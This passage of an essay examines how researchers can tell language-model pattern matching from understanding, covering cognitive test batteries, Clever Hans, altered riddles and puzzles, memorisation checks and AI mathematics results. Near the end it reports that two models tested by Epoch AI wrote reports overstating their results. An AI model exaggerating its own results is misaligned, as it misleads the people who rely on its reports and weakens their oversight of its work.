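In July 2026, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models on text versions of 13 laboratory tasks that psychologists use on people, and compared the answers with published human results. The models often showed the same effects as people, but their mistakes were very different from people's.

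Repeating a list of digits is harder backwards than forwards for both people and models. But people mostly fail because the list is too long to remember, whereas models did much better than people on nine digits forwards and much worse on three digits backwards.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated nine digits forwards correctly | 33% | 75% |
| Repeated three digits backwards correctly | 96% | 61% |
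| Reported a match for an ordinary letter that did not match | 7% | 33% |
| Gave the word when asked for a conflicting colour | 4% | 38% |
| Answered correctly about a character's false belief | 98% | 77% |

The third row comes from a task called 2-back, in which letters appear one at a time and the subject reports whether the current letter is the same as the one two places earlier. After G and V, another G is a match. Some letters are lures, which repeat a recent letter from the wrong position. People report a false match for lures more often than for other nonmatching letters, and so do models. But models also reported a match for a third of those other letters, and they hardly distinguished real matches from lures. Their rate of "match" answers differed by about five percentage points between the two, compared with 37 for people. A researcher who compared only lures with other nonmatching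 letters would miss this and conclude that lures fool models the way they fool people.

The fourth row comes from the Stroop task, in which the word "red" might appear in blue and the subject has to say "blue." Conflict between word and color lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93%, and models' from 93% to 56%. In one memory test, models were less prone to error than people. After being given a list of related words, people often "recognize" a related word that was not on the list. In this test, people did so 46 percentage points more often than with unrelated new words, and models did so 16 points more often.

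Hou and colleagues also compared confidence. They calculated how often a subject was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, counting ties as half, so a score of 50% would mean that confidence did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 71% and models 57%. When asked to bet on their own answers, 37 of the 54 models placed the same bet every time. The models' internal probabilities for their answers were about as informative as people's stated confidence. Many of the models therefore had some information about their own reliability that they did not report, whereas Watson marked its doubt about "Toronto" with five question marks.

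Some of these differences come from the tests. People had to remember the digits and letters and often had to answer quickly, while the models could look back at everything and had no time limit. In the text version of the Stroop task, the colour is also given as a word, which makes the two easier to mix up. Earlier research also suggests that models sometimes fail 2-back because they misunderstand the instructions, which would be an auxiliary demand. But poor memory can't explain why a model reports false matches when it can still see the letters.

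Hou and colleagues used only models that anyone can download, and all but three had to answer without reasoning first. Only those three beat people at telling real matches from lures. The figures may therefore not apply to the leading models of December 2026, which reason at length and are far more capable. Larger models were not consistently closer to people, and even those with 27 billion or more parameters reported too many false matches.

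The results partly support Mancoridis and colleagues, who suspected that machines make errors that exams written for people are not designed to catch. They also show why it is not enough to point out that people find the same tasks hard.

### What shared mistakes would show

People got 42% of the compass questions about nearby things wrong, and a system that guessed without understanding would get 50% wrong. Such a system is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely as a person to make a mistake on one of these questions, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.2. People got only 8% wrong on the questions about actions that change an object, such as pouring water into a cup, so the ratio for those is about 6. Critics should therefore look for mistakes on questions that people find easy, and should test people to find out which questions those are.

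A mistake that people also make is usually not evidence for or against a model's understanding. An exception is a mistake that takes some knowledge to make, like a child's "goed." In one scenario, Ali knocks over an empty container, so the table stays dry. People were about twice as likely to say the table got wet when the container was a teapot as when it was a jar, and models had the same bias. Only a system that has learned something about teapots could have this bias, but it would not have to learn much, since "teapot" and "spill" often appear near each other in text.

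Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if sensitivity to irrelevant details proved that models do not really reason, it would prove the same about people, a conclusion they consider dubious. They see pattern matching as the ordinary way of thinking about a world where details usually matter, not as an inferior substitute for reasoning.

A critic can accept this and still see a difference between people and models. Studdiford and Lupyan agree that a person who says the painting is now south can realize that this is wrong. Someone who usually relies on patterns but checks when it matters has an ability that a system with only patterns would lack. Shared mistakes can't show whether a model has this ability. The high scores of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 might mean that they do check their initial answers. Studdiford and Lupyan think it more likely that training taught these models which patterns suit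 which task, but they could not look inside the models to check.

Their argument makes "it is only pattern matching" a weaker objection than it sounds. The critic has to explain which kind of pattern matching falls short of understanding. Schank could do that for a program that counted words, but it is much harder for a system whose patterns cover stoves, stews and what cooks usually intend.

The third possibility is that models make the same mistakes because they copied them from us, not because they think as we do. Language models learn from what people write, which reflects people's usual assumptions, such as that anyone who turns on a stove near some stew is going to heat it. This would explain why the resemblance was close in stories about kitchens and much looser in laboratory tasks. Text often describes people heating food, but it contains far less that would teach a model to lose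 track of a ninth digit, since people do that because their memory is limited, not because of anything they have read.

This explanation fits both studies, but they used different models and measured resemblance differently, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. Studdiford and Lupyan's checks on word sequences rule out the crudest kind of copying, but the models could still have picked up the assumption from thousands of longer descriptions of people cooking.

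Inheriting errors from people would not show that the models fail to understand, since people also take many of their assumptions from others. Studdiford and Lupyan note that babies have no idea of north and south, and that people learn compass directions through language and culture. An adult who gets the painting wrong is mistaken about something she, too, learned largely from words.

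## Tests meant to separate pattern matching from comprehension

A child who subtracts whenever she sees the word "left" will get much of her arithmetic homework right. If she is asked how many marbles Tom has left after giving away three of his eight, she will answer five, and so will a child who understands the question. Her teacher can detect the habit by asking how many marbles Tom started with if he gave away three and has five left. She will subtract and answer two, but the right answer is eight.

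To separate pattern matching from comprehension, an examiner needs questions like this one, where the familiar pattern and the meaning lead to different answers. These questions should also be easy for anyone who reads them properly, because a wrong answer to a hard question has too many possible causes. The examiner also needs a comparison, such as the ordinary subtraction problem, which shows that the child can do sums.

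### A horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In 1904 crowds in Berlin came to see Clever Hans, a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him, and Hans seemed able to add, read and name the day of the week for a given date. The horse could perform for other questioners when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a hoax.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described how he tested whether the questioners were helping the horse without meaning to. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated each sum knowing the total, Hans got 29 right. Hans also tapped out written numerals correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number, but 8% of the time when nobody present did.

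Repeating each question straight away was a good precaution. If Hans had failed the first time because he was tired or frightened, he should have failed the second time too.

Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 50 of 56 tests (89%) when he could see the questioner and in 2 of 35 (6%) when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain his failures. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, which started Hans tapping, and when he reached the right number they raised their heads very slightly without realizing it. To confirm this, Pfungst asked Hans to add three and four but stayed bent over until the horse had tapped 14 times, and Hans gave 14 as his answer.

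The horse's mistakes also suggested that he was waiting for a signal to stop. In one series where the questioner did not know the number, Hans tapped 14 for 8, 8 for 4, 9 for 7, 17 for 10 and 9 for 3. Every answer was too high. But a horse that was bad at counting might have made the same mistakes, so the controls were needed to tell the two explanations apart.

An unreliable control can be worse than none. Von Osten had first allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen past them. Hans got 72% of those right. Counting them as tests in which he could not see would have put his success rate without visual cues at about 53%, when it was 24% in the tests where he certainly saw nothing. Researchers run the same risk when they give a language model "new" questions that may already have been in its training text.

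### Six principles from research on babies and animals

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people who test AI should learn from experiments like Pfungst's. In *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a keynote at the NeurIPS conference, Mitchell (2025) compared testing AI to studying babies and animals, which also cannot explain what they know. Her written account, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles.

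1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that appears to be smiling is terrified.
2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and run control experiments to test rival explanations.
3. Invent new variations on the questions to see whether the ability holds up. Mitchell's own example is the letter-string analogies in altered alphabets.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers. Many young children can count aloud before they know that the words stand for quantities.
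5. Distinguish performance from competence. A baby who does not search for a toy under a cloth may know that it is there but be unable to coordinate a search.
6. Study the failures, and welcome negative results.

Her second principle is the hardest to follow, because researchers can control only for explanations that somebody has thought of. In one of her examples, researchers who had run several controls reported in 2007 that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they moved the bounce to the scene where the climber was pushed down, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed it. The original team's leader disputed that result, and in 2024 a much larger study by 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.

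The sixth principle amounts to a careful version of the error-analysis argument. If a model scores 88%, Mitchell wants researchers to examine all the answers in the 12% it got wrong, not only the most absurd one.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In June 2026, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues at Princeton published *The Riddle Riddle*, which reports an experiment that meets most of these demands. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They call the altered copies "riddle riddles".

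In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply the day after Sunday. A system that relies on the question's resemblance to the original will still bring up the horse.

The cowboy riddle is easy to remember but isn't the best of the 30 pairs, because his horse could be called Sunday in the copy too. The researchers' more lenient marking scheme accepted that answer as long as he left on Monday. A riddle about a black dog gives a cleaner result. In the original, a car with broken headlights avoids the dog in a town painted black, although the street lights are out. It can do so because it is daytime. The copy is set at night with the street lights working, so the answer "it was daytime" contradicts the question.

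Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, each time in a new conversation. They had to give one definite answer and explain it in a sentence. Another model marked the answers, and its marks closely matched those of a person who checked 240 of them. For comparison, 100 adults each answered three riddles and three copies on paper, with no time limit. The table shows the results under lenient marking, with four of the nine models listed separately.

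| | Riddles correct | Copies correct | Riddles reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |

People and models had nearly the same overall score, 65.8% and 67.9%, but people did much better on the copies than on the riddles, while all nine models did worse on the copies. The overall score does not show this difference. About 91% of the models' mistakes on the copies came from answering as if the question contained a trick.

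These mistakes are some evidence, as measured by the likelihood ratio, that a system can only repeat old answers. People got 19.5% of the copies wrong. If a system that could only repeat old answers got them all wrong, it would be about five times as likely as a person to make a mistake on any one copy.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models respond to how a problem looks and do not evaluate what it requires, but their figures are less clear-cut. The models looked for a trick in 83% of their answers to riddles and 50% of their answers to copies without the trick. People's rate fell further, from 63% to 12%. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in only about 3% of the copies and scored higher on them than people did, so language models do not all have to fail the way Claude Opus 4.6 did.

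The conditions also favoured people. Someone who answers six questions, half of them plain, can notice that not all of them are riddles, whereas each model was given one question at a time. Many of the questions end by asking how something is possible, which nobody would normally ask about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, so it is sensible to suspect a trick. The researchers anticipate this objection and reply that, even if the suspicion is reasonable, the model has not checked whether this question needs a trick. That reply is good for the dog question, where the old answer contradicts the text, but weaker for the cowboy question.

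The biggest limitation is that none of the models used extended reasoning. The researchers tried it with one, Qwen3.5, but its answers took so long that the connection kept timing out. People could take as long as they liked and write down their thoughts, while the models had to answer almost immediately. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with reasoning switched on, so the best available evidence comes from similar tests on the reasoning models of 2025.

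### Had the models memorized the riddles?

Popular riddles and their solutions are all over the internet, so a model might know the answers without working them out. To check, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They had first tried other lengths, but 20% often left it unclear which riddle was meant, and after 60% the remainder was mostly a stock ending that anyone could guess.

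All nine models could finish a riddle about an echo almost word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this for 13 of the 30 riddles, and the models that reproduced more riddles also tended to solve more of them.

When a model's recall of a riddle was better by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the copy were only 0.76 times as high. For a model that would otherwise have had an even chance at both, that means about a 59% chance of solving the riddle and a 43% chance of solving the copy. Better reasoning should have helped with both, so the remembered answer most likely interfered with solving the copy.

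This effect is too small to explain the whole 34-percentage-point gap between riddles and copies. It may be this small partly because the check measures memory for wording, and a model can know a riddle's answer without being able to recite the riddle. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorized equally many riddles and still differed by 51 points on the copies, so evidently a model can know the old answer and not use it.

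### Changing a familiar problem

Researchers can do the same with mathematics by changing the names, numbers or details in a known problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how to combine edits that alter the problem's meaning, which should change the answer, with edits that only reword it, which should not. A model that has memorized the answer may repeat it after the meaning has changed and get a paraphrased version wrong.

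Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing as little of the text as they could. One puzzle involves 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons could end up the same colour.

The chameleons could not all become the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two colours must both be at zero, so the difference between them must also be zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and repeated changes of three cannot bring any of them to zero.

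The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a different yellow one, which turns them all maroon, so the answer is yes and no theory is needed to find it.

The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy ones, where they often reused steps from the harder solution. They included reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which reasoning models override an unusual condition in a question and work on a familiar, more complicated problem instead. More time to reason therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can use it on the wrong problem.

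As a control, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with the same logic but a new setting. In one, football fans replaced the chameleons, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea, and whenever fans of two teams met, both switched to the third. Every model did better on these than on the easy puzzles that resembled the originals. So the models could often do the reasoning, and they failed partly because the puzzles resembled famous ones.

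The main confound is that a near copy of a famous problem looks like a misprint. A librarian asked for "The Grapes of Rats" will fetch the Steinbeck novel, which doesn't mean she failed to understand the request. Similarly, a model that gives the answer to the original chameleon puzzle may have missed the changed number or taken it for a mistake. The football version does not distinguish between these explanations, because it has no famous original for the model to restore. Asking the model to repeat the numbers before answering, or telling it that they are correct, would help.

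In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern with 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions. Instructions to reason in a structured way reliably helped but did not close the gap. The researchers also rewrote any question to which a model had found an unintended but valid answer, so the remaining errors are more likely to be real mistakes.

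A test that changes only the names and numbers in a problem is easier to pass. A model that passes has not simply stored the answer, but it may have stored a template with blanks for the names and numbers. This matters most if the template works only for the usual wording, because the model will then fail on a question like the one about Tom's marbles. A template that works for every problem of its kind is hardly different from the method a good pupil learns.

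Tests that add irrelevant details have a different drawback. Malek and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, including a remark that somebody was very generous, to word problems about people exchanging apples. With enough of these sentences, models sometimes failed to use statements necessary for the answer. But the added sentences made the problems longer, and the models also had trouble with long texts in other tasks. To tell whether irrelevance or length caused the errors, researchers would have to compare irrelevant sentences with an equal amount of relevant text.

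### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot have memorized something written after its training ended, and new exams regularly supply such material. The organizers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, keep each year's six problems secret until the day of the exam. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal.

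This rules out copying the solutions to those problems, but not what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data. Decades of olympiad problems are online with full solutions, and contestants train on them too. Similarity to earlier problems is the main confound in tests of this kind, and is hard to measure because nobody can say exactly how different a problem must be to count as new.

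Mitchell's research group found that a system can also reach the right answer to an unfamiliar puzzle in an unintended way. In their simple visual puzzles, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares change according to a hidden rule, then applies the rule to another grid. The group asked solvers to state the rule as well. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the three reasoning models. The models received the colours as numbers, and one of them based a rule on the numerical values, although the numbers were meant only as labels. According to Mitchell, scores alone therefore overstated how well these models had grasped ideas such as "horizontal" and "inside". A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the stated rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced.

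New test material also doesn't stay new for long. Developers keep training new models on recent text, and a model that can search the web may find an answer published that morning. Unless researchers control for both, they may believe they have kept the answers from a model when they haven't.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The surest way to prevent a model from recalling a stored solution is to give it a problem with no recorded solution. Until recently this test would have been pointless, because models would have failed it, as would nearly all people.

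On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made progress on roughly one in 11. A count of successes, like a count of errors, is hard to interpret without the total number of attempts. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project (2026).

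In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

A problem listed as open sometimes already has a solution that the keeper of the list has not heard of. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions in published papers that the list's keeper had missed. Finding existing solutions could explain a few results on obscure questions, but not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because any earlier proof would be well known.

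Blind search for counterexamples does not explain most AI results on well-known open problems in mathematics. A computer can sometimes refute a conjecture this way with little insight, by trying cases until one fails. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis posted on LessWrong by djbinder, looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on them, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

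The models drew on known methods, as mathematicians do, but at least one proof seems to have gone well beyond them. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

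If understanding means drawing the right conclusions in new cases, a correct proof of an open conjecture is about as strong as evidence from outputs can be, at least for understanding mathematics. The model has to prove the exact statement it was given, so answering a similar, more familiar question would fail. Such a proof is much weaker evidence of understanding everyday language, because a conjecture states everything that matters, while Schank's listener had to realize what a friend's purchase of sleeping pills might mean.

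Models have done less well at inventing ways to train other models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could match a training method that people had recently devised and that was absent from the models' training text. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent one.

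The two models' failure to invent a comparable method is little evidence that they don't understand machine learning. Most people who understand it well have never invented one either, so failure is about as likely with understanding as without it. Success would have been strong evidence of understanding, as it was in mathematics. The exaggerated reports are more worrying in practice, though human researchers sometimes exaggerate too.

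The two results are also hard to compare. Epoch AI tested released models on one task, while OpenAI's mathematics came from an unreleased model and about 4,000 problems. A mathematician can check each step of a proof by reasoning, but someone developing a training method has to run slow, expensive experiments whose results may be due to chance.

### Hard theorems and easy questions

A model's failure on an easy question is not reliable evidence that its success on a hard one was fake, nor does the success reliably show that the failure was a trivial slip. We are drawn to both inferences because we are used to people, in whom these abilities usually go together. Someone who can prove a new theorem can nearly always explain how a driver saw a dog under working street lights.

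Some of the contrast comes from comparing different systems. The models that made mistakes on the riddles dated from early 2026 or before and had to answer immediately. A later model produced the October mathematics. Nobody has reported giving it the riddles, and it might well get nearly all of them right.

Malek and colleagues found that the same models solved hard chameleon puzzles but failed easy ones. The hard puzzles were famous, so the models may have remembered the solutions. When a system solves a famous problem but fails a similar, simpler one, recall explains both results well, but it can't explain how a system produces a new proof.

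A more promising explanation is that models tend to reuse a known answer when a question resembles a familiar one, and otherwise work the answer out. An open problem has no known answer to reuse. The easy questions that models get wrong are mostly close variants of well-known ones, and models did better on the chameleon puzzle when it was reworded to be about football fans. On this view, the same system can both match patterns and reason, but has difficulty recognizing when a familiar pattern doesn't apply. People have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. For example, some mistook 798 for an odd number.

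Researchers could test this explanation. If it is right, a model's failures on easy questions should be mostly on those that resemble famous problems, and it should rarely fail on equally easy questions that don't. The car wash question does not fit perfectly, since it was not a well-known riddle when so many models got it wrong, although questions about whether to walk a short distance are common. If models failed just as often on easy questions that resemble no familiar problem, the critics would have a much stronger case.

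Even if the prediction holds, the failures matter to anyone who uses these systems. A patient whose symptoms resemble a common illness except in one respect needs a doctor who notices the exception, and the doctor's skill in other areas, such as mathematics, would not make up for missing it.

### What each test can rule out

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the answer from the questioner, as with Clever Hans | Unintended help from the questioner | Any other cue that nobody has thought of |
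| Winograd schemas | Choosing by grammar or simple word association | Shortcuts learned from further training on similar questions |
| Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet | Relying on the familiar alphabet | Whether failures come from trouble with counting |
| Defining a concept, then using it | Merely reciting the definition | How often people who know the definition also fail |
| Errands with and without a reason to take the car | A habit of always answering "drive" | Whether the result extends to other kinds of requirement |
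| Riddles with the trick removed | Repeating the riddle's usual answer | Whether a model that fails could succeed with time to reason |
| Famous puzzles made easy | Reusing the solution to the original | Whether a model that fails missed the change or took it for a misprint |
| The same easy logic in a new setting | Inability to do the reasoning, if the model succeeds | Why it fails when the setting is familiar |
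| New names and numbers | A stored answer | A stored template, which may or may not work in general |
| Added irrelevant details | Using every detail regardless of its meaning | Whether failures come from the extra length |
| Questions written after training | A stored copy of the question and answer | Piecing together answers to similar questions |
| Problems that nobody had solved | A stored solution, if the problem really was open | How well the model understands everyday language |
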